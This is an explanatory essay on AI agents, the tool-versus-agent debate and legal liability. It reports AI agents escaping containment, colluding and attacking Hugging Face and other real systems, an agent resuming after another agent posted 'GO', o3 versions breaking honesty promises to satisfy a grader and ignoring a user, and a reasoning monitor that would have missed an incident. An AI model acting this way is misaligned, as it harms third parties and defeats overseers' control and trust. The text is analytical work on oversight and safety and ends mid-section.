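The largest incident was the attack on Hugging Face in July. OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill, with reduced safeguards. It meant to keep them isolated from one another and off the internet. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face. The agents took control of servers there and obtained some private data. They also gained full administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). About 95% of the attacking agents ran on an unreleased research model, and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already in public use.

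Besides Hugging Face, the outside targets included an application that a customer was running on Modal, another cloud platform. An agent looking for answers to its task took control of the application on 9 July. The agent found nothing helpful there, but OpenAI says the break-in gave it a base for later attacks.

Anthropic searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found four incidents in which Claude models had broken into real systems during security exercises. Each model had to retrieve a secret from a fictional target and was told it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open.

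| Model | What it did | How it treated the target |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published malicious software that 15 outside systems installed, then entered a security company's database | As a simulation, despite strong evidence that it was real |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Downloaded a company's user data in bulk and deleted records | As a real company that it assumed was part of the exercise |
| Internal research model | Broke into the accounts of unrelated organisations | As a copy of the internet, until it recognised the mistake and stopped |
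| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems after it couldn't abort its task | Not yet studied in depth |

The UK AI Security Institute reported another incident in August, in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet. That time the testers had deliberately given it internet access, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

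### Faulty tools or misdirected goals?

Much of the evidence points to failures by people. McKerchar's post for the security company Sophos, *When AI doesn't know the target is real*, calls the Hugging Face breach more of a containment story than an attacker story. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI's staff had noticed agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet in late May, and that the company failed to act on several such signs. An estimated 30 to 40% of the ExploitGym tasks were impossible to complete in the permitted way. OpenAI later found that its models could become more than 100 times less likely to compromise its infrastructure when they ran with ChatGPT's instructions and surrounding software.

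Researchers doubt that better containment alone would prevent a repeat, according to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026). The agents recognised in their written reasoning that the attack was out of scope and unethical, yet more than 90% of the 533 agents active on their message board at its height quickly joined in. Unlike a faulty tool, which doesn't find a way around a repair, the agents regained internet access the same day that OpenAI rebuilt the service they had been misusing.

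In July, Anthropic described its incidents as closer to operational failures, mainly because the models kept writing that they were in a simulation. It then restarted the models partway through the incidents with altered evidence, which is close to the test that Kenton and colleagues proposed. When the researchers added clues that the attack was unauthorised, Opus 4.7 went ahead much less often. When they made it clearer to Mythos 5 that its surroundings were real, the model acknowledged possible harm more often but behaved much as before, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Its actions depended far more on the task than on the risk of harm. Anthropic now attributes the incidents to recklessness and to reasoning biased towards continuing.

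These goals were narrow. In its four cases, Anthropic found no sign that the models had any aim beyond the assigned task or tried to hide what they had done. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were mainly trying to fool the program that would score them. They already had the answers but expected the scorer to also check how they had obtained them, so they searched Hugging Face for clues about how the scorer worked. OpenAI wasn't running that check, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

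A defender of the tool view can therefore argue that the goal still came from people, since developers train agents to score well, and that these agents were tools given the wrong goal. That is largely right, but it doesn't fit the finding that some agents took on goals from other agents. One agent stopped because it was about to run unauthorised code on a real company's systems, then continued when another agent posted "GO". No user or developer had set that aim, although OpenAI thinks the communication came from training in which agents learn to work together. Other agents refused to take part, and a few tried to stop the transfer of private data.

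Poor containment explains how the agents could do so much damage, but misdirected goals better explain why hundreds of them tried. Training seems able to reduce the problem without eliminating it. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1.

### Why different goals can lead to the same behaviour

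A system with an ordinary goal may still seek things nobody asked it to, because most goals are easier to reach with more time and resources. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro made this argument in 2008, and researchers now call it instrumental convergence.

Suppose an agent has an 80% chance of finishing a job if it keeps running, but a 10% chance that someone will switch it off first. Its chance of finishing is 0.9 × 0.8, or 72%. Preventing the shutdown would raise that to 80%, whatever the job was. Money, passwords and computing power would also improve its chances at many jobs.

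The Hugging Face attack provides some evidence for this. OpenAI found that some agents stopped considering what would help their own tasks and began collecting access and credentials that might be useful to the group. But the agents didn't treat staying switched on as valuable in itself. Wijk and colleagues describe agents that volunteered for experiments likely to ruin their own attempts, and some of them crashed or ended their own runs. Other agents recruited volunteers that had little of their budget left or no longer expected to pass. This is consistent with the theory, in which staying switched on is a means to an end, so an agent that can no longer succeed gains nothing by continuing.

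Instrumental convergence describes an incentive that other incentives can outweigh. Preventing the shutdown adds eight percentage points to the chance of success, so a penalty that outweighs this gain would make interfering a bad choice. A system that answers one question and stops has almost nothing to gain from more time or money. The incentive is strongest for agents with long jobs and broad permissions, and companies are building more of these.

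### Do models have preferences of their own?

If training gave a model stable values, they might affect its behaviour in every task. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, looked for such values by giving 23 language models pairs from a list of 500 possible events and asking which they would prefer. The researchers then gave each event x an average value μ(x) and a variance σ²(x) that best fitted a model's answers, using the formula

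P(x preferred to y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)))

Φ (phi) converts the result into a probability using the normal (bell-shaped) distribution. For example, if the averages differ by 1 and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose x about 84% of the time.

The formula fitted larger models better. The largest models also had circular preferences, such as A over B, B over C and C over A, in fewer than 1% of the sets of three options the researchers sampled. Some of the values were disturbing. GPT-4o's answers implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, and that it valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. Larger models were more opposed to future changes in their values, but also to gaining power by coercion.

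Later experiments suggest that these preferences are less stable. *Incoherent Values?* (Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar, 2026) used seven versions of each of 100 events, from least to most desirable, and compared every version with 30 fixed alternatives. A model with coherent values should never become less likely to choose an event as the event becomes more desirable. Without extra reasoning, GPT-5.4 met this standard in 41% of comparisons and the smaller GPT-5.4 Mini in 54%. Reasoning raised the figures to 59% and 74%, so the larger model was less coherent with and without it. The standard is strict, because even one small drop in the likelihood of choosing the event across the seven versions counts as a failure.

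Models' choices also vary with the setting. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) asked five models to make such choices while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script, or with no setting at all. The models' preferences stayed in broadly the same order, but the rates at which they would trade one outcome for another typically changed by a factor of about 2.5. For example, a model that traded ten lives for one in a news article might trade four or 25 for one in a school essay. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, had already warned that survey-style tests of models' cultural values often omit basic reliability checks.

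The most important criticism is that the preferences may have little effect on what models do. In Zhou and Ackerman's *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026), seven models ranked outcomes consistently, much as Mazeika and colleagues had found. The researchers then had each model write essays, translations, grant proposals and reports on technical failures for a competition. If the work won, a sponsor would fund an outcome the model had ranked either high or low. Judges who didn't know which outcome was at stake preferred the work done for the high-ranked one 51.2% of the time, indistinguishable from chance. None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable benefit, whereas telling the models to try hard improved the work in 25 of them.

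A model can therefore rank outcomes consistently without working harder for the ones it ranks highly, so these rankings are weak evidence that it has purposes of its own. But the models did produce worse work when winning would fund something harmful, an outcome the researchers chose because training had probably discouraged it. Strong training against an outcome can evidently affect how models act, even when nobody has told them to do worse work.

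### Training for a score

There is better evidence that training can instil the aim of getting high scores. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one reinforcement learning run without safety training. They wanted to know whether the model did what its developers intended or what it expected the grader (the automated process that scores its answers) to reward. These are usually the same, so ordinary behaviour can't show which one a model is following.

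The researchers therefore made the grader's preferences conflict with those of OpenAI's leaders by training two copies of each version on invented documents. One copy's documents stated that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leaders prefer honesty, and the other's stated the reverse. Both copies then got a programming task that they could complete only by breaking an explicit promise to be honest.

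| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader supposedly rewarded finishing | Broke it when the grader supposedly rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The difference grew from 16 percentage points to 78. The late version's honesty depended almost entirely on what it had learned about the grader, and it often stated this choice explicitly in its reasoning. In another example, a user asked for an odd number, but accompanying information suggested that a grader would reward even ones, and the model wrote that it would ignore the user.

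These were unfinished versions of o3, and the increase varied by task. The experiment also can't show whether a model seeks approval for its own sake or for another purpose, such as avoiding further changes to its values. Even so, the result is stronger evidence against the tool view than the preference surveys are, because it measures a model's behavior instead of its stated preferences.

Developers can respond by making the grader reward what they want. But a model that correctly predicts what the grader will reward scores as well as one that follows its developers' intentions, so training may not distinguish between them. The two behave differently when the grader is wrong or absent. The agents that attacked Hugging Face had instructions to use only the intended method, yet spent days trying to satisfy a scorer they had misunderstood.

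### Who directs a system that nobody can check?

Suppose a finance minister asks an AI to choose between two budgets, and nobody in the ministry can tell whether its forecasts are sound. The minister signs the budget, but the AI has in effect chosen it. A system could gain this influence even if it had no goals of its own and followed every instruction.

The historian Yuval Noah Harari, who argues in *Nexus* (2024) that AI is an agent and not a tool, warns that it could create financial products too complex for any person to understand. In August 2025 Geoffrey Hinton, who shared a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, said that AI might one day control people as easily as an adult can bribe a three-year-old with candy. These are predictions, and Hinton's assumes a system that tries to control people, whereas the minister's problem requires only advice that people can't evaluate.

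A good reply is that people already depend on experts whose work they can't judge directly. Patients can't assess a surgeon's technique, but they can find out how earlier patients fared, ask another surgeon and sue for negligence. Users can check an AI's record when it often gives the same kind of advice and the results appear quickly. A record is much less useful for a decision such as whether to go to war, which a country makes rarely and can't repeat to see how a different choice would have turned out.

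Second opinions also work less well with AI advisers. If two advisers are each wrong 10% of the time and their errors are independent, both will be wrong 1% of the time. Two copies of one model tend to make the same errors, so both could be wrong nearly 10% of the time. Using models from different companies would help, but they learn from much of the same text.

The Hugging Face investigation shows how this dependence arises. Wijk and colleagues had six days to study about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. They had GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation, do most of the reading. It made errors that they didn't notice for some time, and they couldn't rule out that it had misled them. They still kept a good deal of control, because they chose the questions, checked what they could and published their doubts. But they could not have done a similar investigation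 in six days without AI.

AI supervisors can make the same errors as the systems they supervise. Anthropic tested a monitor that reads models' reasoning for signs of sabotage or extreme recklessness. The monitor would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because it accepted the model's statements that its environment was not real.

### Is it wrong to use AI merely as a tool?

Immanuel Kant held that nobody should treat a person merely as a means. This allows a passenger to use a taxi driver to get home, but the passenger still owes the driver payment and respect. Many philosophers extend some protection to any being with interests, meaning any being whose life can go well or badly for it. If an AI had interests, people would be wrong to treat it as they treat a drill, however obedient it was.

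Nobody knows whether any AI has interests. Passing a test of agency doesn't settle the question. A company that changes its prices when its customers change also counts as an agent under Kenton and colleagues' definition, and companies don't suffer. Preferences would be better evidence if they guided behaviour consistently, but experiments so far suggest that most don't. A model's statements about its feelings are also weak evidence, because it learned to write from people who described their own feelings.

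Long, Sebo and colleagues argued in *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (2024) that there is a realistic possibility that some AI systems will, in the near future, be conscious or have the kind of agency that matters morally. Others think consciousness requires a living body, in which case no language model could have it. If people treat AI that matters morally as a tool, they might mistreat a huge number of beings, but protecting AI that doesn't matter morally could make it harder to correct and let its makers escape blame, as Joanna Bryson feared.

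This uncertainty is a good reason to study the question and take easy precautions, but not to stop supervising AI now. Even if an AI had interests, people could still be responsible for what it does, just as a dog's owner is responsible for what the dog does and also has a duty not to mistreat it. Whether the AI should be a legal person would be a separate question.

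## Could a superintelligence be built to remain a tool?

The agents that attacked Hugging Face could act on the outside world, and training had given them an aim their users didn't share. Researchers have proposed very capable systems that would lack one or both of these features. For such a proposal to be useful, the system would have to do the work that buyers want and remain a tool both after training and when people use it. Somebody would also have to stop competitors from building agents instead.

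### Tool AI and its critics

In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, who then helped run the charity evaluator GiveWell, reviewed the organisation now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, he objected that the institute assumed advanced AI would be an agent. He offered Google Maps as an alternative model. It scores possible routes and displays the best one, and a driver who dislikes that route can ask for another. Nothing in the program's design would lead it to trick the driver into taking a particular route.

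According to Karnofsky, tools and agents differ in their instructions. Both use the data they have to calculate which action would most increase some quantity. An agent then carries out the action, whereas a tool displays it with its likely effects and some alternatives. If programmers can separate the calculation from the execution, they can leave out the execution. A tool that needed more data could recommend collecting it. It could even help design a better tool, provided the process stopped after a set number of rounds.

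Eliezer Yudkowsky replied for the institute that not letting a program carry out its plans would remove less of the danger than Karnofsky thought. A program can't check every possible plan, so it has to search selectively, and it may have to invent new methods to find better plans than people can. His example was the Rubik's Cube. Researchers needed about thirty years to establish that 20 moves are always enough to solve it, and they succeeded only by writing new software. A program that planned better than humanity would have to do that kind of research itself.

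Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* describes an experiment in which researchers used a search program to evolve an oscillating circuit without a capacitor, a part that seemed indispensable. The winning design used the tracks on its circuit board as an aerial and amplified signals from nearby computers. The search had no desires, but it still found a solution its designers hadn't imagined.

Yudkowsky also doubted that people could check the plans. If a program recommends a DNA sequence for a protein that cures cancer, even an expert can't tell whether it will work by reading the sequence. Telling the program to make its plans understandable creates a new problem, because if it chooses its words by their predicted effect on the reader, a comforting falsehood may score best.

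A partial solution to that problem is for the program to score each plan as if someone had carried it out, then describe the highest-scoring plan by fixed rules, without predicting how the reader will react. A plan that sounds terrible then ranks as high as an appealing one with the same results. People can also test many things they don't understand. A laboratory can make the protein, and Lean can check a proof. Yudkowsky's objection is strongest for plans that nobody can try out on a small scale, such as a new constitution.

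Language models fit neither man's picture well, because they first became general by predicting text, not by scoring actions. Developers can still separate calculation from execution by removing an agent's harness, which turns it back into an adviser. But this doesn't undo the effects of training, which can appear even when a model is only answering a question. For example, a late version of o3 ignored a request for an odd number because it expected a grader to reward an even one.

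### Oracle, genie, sovereign and tool

Bostrom sorted possible superintelligences into four types. Suppose that a hospital wants to shorten its waiting times.

| Type | What it does | How the hospital might use it |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle | Answers questions and does nothing else | Asks which changes would shorten waits the most |
| Genie | Carries out a command, then waits for another | Orders it to rewrite next month's staff rota |
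| Sovereign | Acts on its own towards a long-term goal | Tells it to keep waits short, then lets it hire staff and buy equipment for years |
| Tool | Produces results without pursuing a goal | Enters several rotas and compares the predicted waits |

An oracle that looks just like a tool from outside may be an agent that people have confined to answering questions. Its safety then depends on the confinement or on its goals.

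Bostrom thought the choice of type mattered less than it seems. *Superintelligence 15* (2014), Katja Grace's reading guide to the chapter, summarises his point that each type could more or less imitate the others. If someone keeps asking an oracle what to do next and follows every answer, the two together act as a sovereign. An oracle that works perfectly could also give its owner enormous power.

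A genie has to work out what its user means. In *AIs as Modern Genies*, Schneier and Raghavan describe a real agent that booked someone into a full gym class by finding a way to cancel other people's reservations. According to Arbital's *Task-directed AGI*, a genie might be easier to make safe than a sovereign because each order has a limited scope and the genie can ask questions before and during the job.

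A genie could also describe its plan before acting, but *Superintelligence 15* points out that any preview has to leave out nearly everything. A genie that misunderstands what people value may not know which details would alarm them.

### Why tools tend to become agents

In 2016 the pseudonymous writer Gwern argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that agents would be more intelligent than tools and would outcompete them commercially. The commercial argument is that a tool has to wait for a person. A car's stability control can't wait for the driver's permission to brake one wheel, and a trading program that waited for approval would lose money to one that didn't.

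Events since 2025 support this argument. More than 1,000 copies of Fable 5.2 worked for eight days to design an operating system. If each copy had issued one command a minute, a person taking ten seconds to approve each command would have needed about 16 working years. *Aren't AIs just tools?* (If Anyone Builds It) notes that AI companies are making their systems more agentic because users want it. Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist, told Fortune (2026) that the pressure to automate work and cut costs is "irresistible". Waiting for human review matters less in some businesses. For example, a drug company that spends years on clinical trials loses little by having a chemist read an AI's suggestions first.

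Gwern's other argument is that systems learn better when they can choose what to do. Suppose a program has to find the dose, between 0 and 1,000 milligrams, at which a drug starts to work. It would need results from about a thousand random doses to find the threshold to within roughly a milligram. If it can choose each dose after seeing the last result, it can halve the range every time and would need only about ten doses, provided the results are clear.

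Gwern extends this to a network's choices about which parts of a problem to focus on, how long to compute, which examples to train on and how to design another network. AlphaGo reached professional standard by predicting human moves but became superhuman by playing against itself. A system trained only on experts' decisions may also learn little about disasters, because experts avoid the mistakes that lead to them.

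Language models have since improved a great deal through this kind of training, as o3's lead over GPT-4o showed. Today's models also choose how long to reason and when to search the web, but AI has only begun to choose its own research.

Most of the choices in Gwern's argument also give a system no power over anyone. Picking a training example doesn't affect the outside world, and a person can use AlphaGo just to suggest moves. The argument therefore shows that the most capable systems will probably learn by acting, but not that people must let them act in the world. But such training can also teach a system to pursue its score, as it did with o3.

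Even a system without this habit could lead its users to let it act as an agent. *Tools want to become agents* gives the hypothetical example of an owner asking a tool for the best plan within the owner's means. The tool itself may be the owner's most capable resource, so the best plan could be to let it act.

### Comprehensive AI services

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019), an engineer, proposed getting superintelligent performance from many systems instead of one, an approach he calls comprehensive AI services. Lee (2021) explains in *Implications of the Comprehensive AI Services Framework on AI Safety Research* that each service performs a specific task and delivers bounded results using bounded time and resources. A drug company might use separate services to review earlier studies, propose molecules and predict side effects. Each would return its results and stop, and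 people would decide what to do with the results.

Drexler expected AI research to work in the same way. Services that write code, design training methods and test models could improve AI quickly without any single system improving itself. Agents would be one kind of product rather than the source of progress. Developers could make collusion harder by using independently built systems to check one another's work and by limiting what each system knows.

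Bounded services could do much of what buyers want, since a lot of paid work already comes as separate jobs with a budget and a deadline. They are less suited to an open-ended instruction such as "increase our profits", because someone has to keep noticing what needs doing next. Companies have also found it convenient to use one general model for many jobs rather than a collection of specialized ones.

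The Hugging Face attack shows how limits on individual systems can fail. Each agent had its own test to complete, but many of them worked together anyway. Nearly all the attackers ran on the same model, so Drexler's independent checks were missing. Many companies run teams of agents this way. A safer arrangement would need different models, separate networks and ordinary controls like those Narayanan and Kapoor recommend.

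A company could adopt Drexler's design without any new law. But a competitor could connect the same services in a loop and give them an open-ended goal. Preventing that would require rules on how companies combine services, because each service might be harmless by itself.

### Scientist AI

Bengio wants to build a system that predicts the world but has no preferences about what happens in it. In June 2025 he launched LawZero, a Montreal nonprofit that began with 15 researchers and nearly $30 million, according to Campus Technology's *New Nonprofit to Work Toward Safer, Truthful AI* (2025). Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) describe the system, which they call "Scientist AI", in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*. It has a world model, which generates theories to explain data, and an inference machine, which uses those theories to estimate the probability of an answer. They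 propose using it to help scientists, to block dangerous actions by agents, and to help people build superintelligence more safely.

Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, give a more detailed design with four parts:

1. *Contextualisation* rewrites the training data to separate established facts from things that people have said. "This pill cures colds" becomes "The maker wrote that this pill cures colds".
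2. *The Predictor* estimates the probability that a statement is true, given the data and any other information in the question.
3. *The Explainer* proposes statements that would help to answer the question, such as the steps of a proof. The Predictor estimates how likely these are and averages over several explanations.
4. *The guardrail*, which is ordinary software, uses the Predictor's estimates of harm to decide whether to release an answer.

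An ordinary language model learns to write more sentences like the pill advertisement. The Predictor has to explain why the advertisement exists. Suppose that 5% of such pills work, and that makers advertise a cure for 95% of the pills that work and 60% of those that don't. By Bayes' rule, the probability that an advertised pill works is

(0.05 × 0.95) / (0.05 × 0.95 + 0.95 × 0.60) ≈ 0.08

The advertisement is therefore weak evidence, raising the probability from 5% to about 8%.

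The most important restriction is on training. A system rewarded for accurate election forecasts might learn to publish forecasts that cause the result they predict. The Predictor learns from a fixed dataset, and its developers never reward it for what happens after people see its answers. Bengio and colleagues call this consequence invariance. The Predictor may still forecast the effects of its own answers, but training must not favour answers because of those effects.

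The guardrail compares the probability of a specified harm if the system releases an answer, p₁, with the probability if it withholds the answer, p₀. It calculates

ln(p₁ / (1 − p₁)) − ln(p₀ / (1 − p₀))

and withholds the answer if the result reaches a threshold. With a threshold of 1, it would block an answer that raised the risk from 0.01% to 0.1%, which gives 2.3. It would allow one that raised the risk from 1% to 2%, which gives 0.7, although that adds about eleven times as much risk. Developers would need to choose the threshold carefully, and the design also sets a limit on the total risk from all the answers together. The rule assumes that withholding an answer is safe, which may not be true in an emergency ward.

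### How strong is the safety case?

Bengio and colleagues also try to show that training is unlikely to produce a Predictor with hidden goals. Their main result is

chance of a dangerous Predictor ≤ C × R

To define R, they group Predictors with random initial settings by score on the training objective. R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any group, and C is the most that training could multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were a thousand, the chance of a dangerous Predictor would be at most one in a million.

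They argue that R is tiny because serious harm would require the Predictor to underestimate danger in a coordinated way across many answers. They expect C to be small because nothing in training rewards such a pattern. The proof is simple algebra if C has a limit, but nobody has measured either number for a real system. The claim about C is the weaker part of the case, because training might favour an ability to plan that improves predictions, and that ability could make coordinated deception far more common. The researchers reply that deception would usually reduce accuracy or appear in the Explainer's statements, but they accept that a network may hold beliefs it can't put into words.

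The result covers only hidden goals, not honest mistakes, deliberate misuse, agents built around the Predictor, or several Predictors that interact. Even an honest Predictor can miss a danger if the data contain no sign of it. The whole design depends on contextualisation, and the researchers specify what it must achieve but don't provide a finished method.

LawZero's main result so far is this mathematical argument, not a working Scientist AI. Its *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) proposes experiments to test the argument's assumptions. LawZero has also experimented on existing language models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. Researchers disturbed a model's internal activity while it processed one sentence, then asked it which sentence that was. LawZero reports that the models often answered perfectly. Some developers use one of these disturbances during training, so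 a model might be able to tell when it is being trained. That is a reason to worry about current models, but the experiments don't test the Scientist AI design.

A working Scientist AI would suit buyers who want forecasts, diagnoses or hypotheses. Someone who wants a tax return filed would still need an agent, with the Scientist AI checking its actions as a guardrail. LawZero is studying how to build agents on top of the Predictor, and other users could build them without the guardrail.

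Ordinary business practice could also bring goals back through training. Companies often test several versions of a product on customers and keep the most popular. Doing this with a Predictor would select it for the effects of its answers, which the design forbids. A law could ban this kind of selection and require independent guardrails on powerful agents, but inspectors would need access to companies' training records. Bengio doesn't think a technical solution is enough. He told Fortune that even a safe method could be misused "in the wrong hands for political reasons".

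### Aguirre's three properties

In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who leads the Future of Life Institute, warns against building systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence. He thinks systems with one or two of these properties can be powerful tools. A self-driving car, for example, is autonomous and skilled but can't do much except drive. A chatbot can be intelligent and general while leaving every action to its user.

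Under his proposal, rules become stricter as a system gains more of the three properties, and developers bear the heaviest liability for systems with all three. He also proposes limiting computation to 10^27 operations for training a system and 10^20 operations a second for running it. The limit for running a system is roughly the output of 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips at full speed. Governments would track large groups of chips and require controls built into the hardware.

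The proposal would now require governments to restrict products that customers already use. When Aguirre published it in March 2025, agents could do little without help, but by the end of 2026 companies were selling agents that combined all three properties to a considerable degree. Buyers would still have narrow systems that design proteins and general advisers that help lawyers, but neither could replace an agent that finishes a long job overnight.

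Autonomy is also the easiest of the three properties to restore. Anyone with access to a capable general adviser can connect it to software that carries out its suggestions. A company can refuse such use on its own servers, but it can't control a model whose weights people have downloaded. Regulators would have to restrict access to general advisers to keep them from becoming agents.

The training limit already looks too high, since most of the Claude models released in 2026 needed less than a tenth of the computation that Aguirre would allow. Governments would have to keep lowering the limit as algorithms improved. The limit on running a system would do more to prevent an intelligence explosion, because it restricts how many copies can work together. Inspectors would have to treat copies in different data centres as one system, or a company could avoid the limit by dividing them up.

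Better tool design can't stop someone from building an agent instead, but Aguirre's proposal at least addresses that problem. In 2012, Karnofsky considered that someone racing for power might launch an agent anyway, and he thought security should be used to prevent it. A superintelligent tool would make that security more urgent, because its users could ask it how to build an agent.

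## How should the law treat AI that acts on its own?

Suppose a furniture retailer rents an AI agent from a developer and tells it to find out why a delivery of printed catalogues is late. The agent finds a password that someone left in public code. Although nobody told it to break in, it uses the password to enter the printing firm's computers and deletes files while looking for the order. The printer loses €200,000 of business, and some of its other customers lose family photographs they had sent in for albums.

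The agent has no money and no legal standing, so the printer and its customers would have to claim against a company.

| Kind of claim | Who could bring it | Against whom | What they would have to prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product liability (EU) | Customers who lost photographs | Mainly the developer | That a defect caused the loss |
| Negligence | The printer, perhaps its customers | Retailer, developer or both | Carelessness that led to foreseeable harm |
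| Employer's liability | The printer | Retailer | That the software counts as an employee or similar agent |
| Anti-hacking law (US) | The printer or prosecutors | Retailer, developer or both | Usually, that the company intended the access |

### Product liability

In the European Union, the customers have the easiest claim. Under the Product Liability Directive (2024/2853), the maker of a defective product is liable without proof of carelessness, and software now counts as a product. Germany's version of the law covers software on a device, in the cloud or in an AI application, according to Greenberg Traurig's *New German Product Liability Regime* (2026). A product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect, and few people would expect an AI to commit a break-in while doing routine work.

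The printer can't claim under the directive, which compensates people, not companies. The directive covers damage to data only if the data were for private use, according to *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* on the German site ifun.de. The photographs qualify, but they may have had no market price, and national law determines how much, if anything, to award for non-financial losses.

Customers would struggle to prove a defect if nobody could follow what the agent did, so the directive lets courts order companies to disclose evidence. In Germany, a court will presume the product was defective if the defendant disobeys such an order, according to A&O Shearman's *New Product Liability Act Promulgated* (2026). Germany, unlike Finland, also lets makers argue that the science of the time could not have revealed the defect. Several AI companies have now disclosed break-ins by their own agents, so a developer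 would have trouble using that argument here.

The new rules cover products that reach the market from 9 December 2026, and all 27 member states are supposed to write them into national law by then. By late summer, only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). Twelve others had drafts, and Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known public progress. Germany published its law on 27 October. If a country misses the deadline, customers there generally can't enforce the directive directly against a private company. Judges can only interpret the older national law in line with the directive as far as possible.

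An agent already on sale in November stays under the old rules, but Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* notes that a substantial modification or update may bring an older product under the new ones. AI companies update their products often, so the new rules could soon apply to many of these agents.

American law is less settled. In 2025 a federal court in Florida let product liability claims against the chatbot company Character Technologies go ahead. According to Senator Josh Hawley's office, a bill called the AI LEAD Act would classify AI systems as products nationwide (*Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*).

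### Negligence

The printer would probably sue for negligence, and would have to show that the retailer or the developer failed to take reasonable precautions against foreseeable harm. The Indian Express' *Who is liable when AI goes rogue?* reports that lawyers think such breaches will be easier to call foreseeable as they become more common. A retailer would seem careless if it gave its agent unlimited internet access and never checked what it did, but might not if it followed the developer's safety instructions.

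In the Los Angeles Times article *AI agents are hacking companies. Who's legally responsible?* (2026), Jack Nelson, a security executive and lawyer at the software company Ivanti, compares an AI company to someone who owns a tiger and leaves its cage unlocked. In this comparison, the owner is liable for negligence because they left the cage unlocked. American law is usually stricter and makes tiger owners pay for the harm their tigers do even if the cage was locked.

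Neither company could easily escape liability by blaming the agent. Air Canada came close to trying this after its chatbot told Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had died, that he could claim a reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of buying his ticket. The airline's policy didn't allow claims after travel. When Moffatt sued, Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for what the chatbot had told him. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal interpreted this as arguing that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called the argument "a remarkable submission". The tribunal held that the chatbot was just part of the airline's website and ordered Air Canada to pay C$812.02, including interest and fees.

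This small-claims decision doesn't bind other courts, and it is of limited help to the printer. Air Canada owed Moffatt a duty of care because he was its customer, and the tribunal found that the airline had been careless about the chatbot's accuracy. The printer isn't the developer's customer and would still have to prove that the developer was careless.

California has written the same principle into law. Since January 2026, section 1714.46 of the state's Civil Code (as reproduced by FindLaw) has barred a company that developed, modified or used an AI from arguing in its defense that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". The company can still dispute that it caused or could have foreseen the harm, or argue that someone else shares the blame.

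A nonprofit, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, relies on this section in a lawsuit against OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026). OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit". Hugging Face chose not to sue. The nonprofit doesn't believe any agents have hacked it, and it wants a court order rather than damages, according to California Political Review's *Advocates sue OpenAI over Hugging Face hack under California anti-hacking law* (2026). This could be a problem, because section 1714.46 concerns harm "to the plaintiff".

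Contracts may decide who finally bears the cost. One large AI provider's terms make business customers "solely responsible" for its AI's mistakes, according to the law firm Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn’t Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026). The printer never agreed to those terms, so it could still sue the developer, but the developer might then try to recover the money from the retailer.

### Why a human employee would be easier to sue over

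If a clerk at the retailer had broken into the printer's computers to trace the delivery, the retailer might well have to pay even if it had trained and supervised the clerk properly. Employers are liable for wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work, but usually not for a "frolic", in which an employee departs from that work for their own purposes.

Unlike an employee, a computer program can't be a legal agent under the Restatement (Third) of Agency, an influential summary of American law. It is an instrument of the person using it. Dickinson Wright thinks this works against companies, because they can't defend themselves by arguing that a tool was on a "frolic", as they can when an employee acts for purposes unrelated to the job. But it also helps companies, because people are usually liable for harm done with an ordinary tool only if they were careless. A careful retailer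 might therefore owe the printer nothing for damage that it would have had to pay for if a clerk had caused it.

*The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024), by the law professors Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin, proposes holding AI programs to objective standards of behaviour and making the people and companies that use them responsible when the programs fall short. The printer would then have to show that the agent had behaved unreasonably, which is much easier than showing that the retailer had.

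### Anti-hacking law

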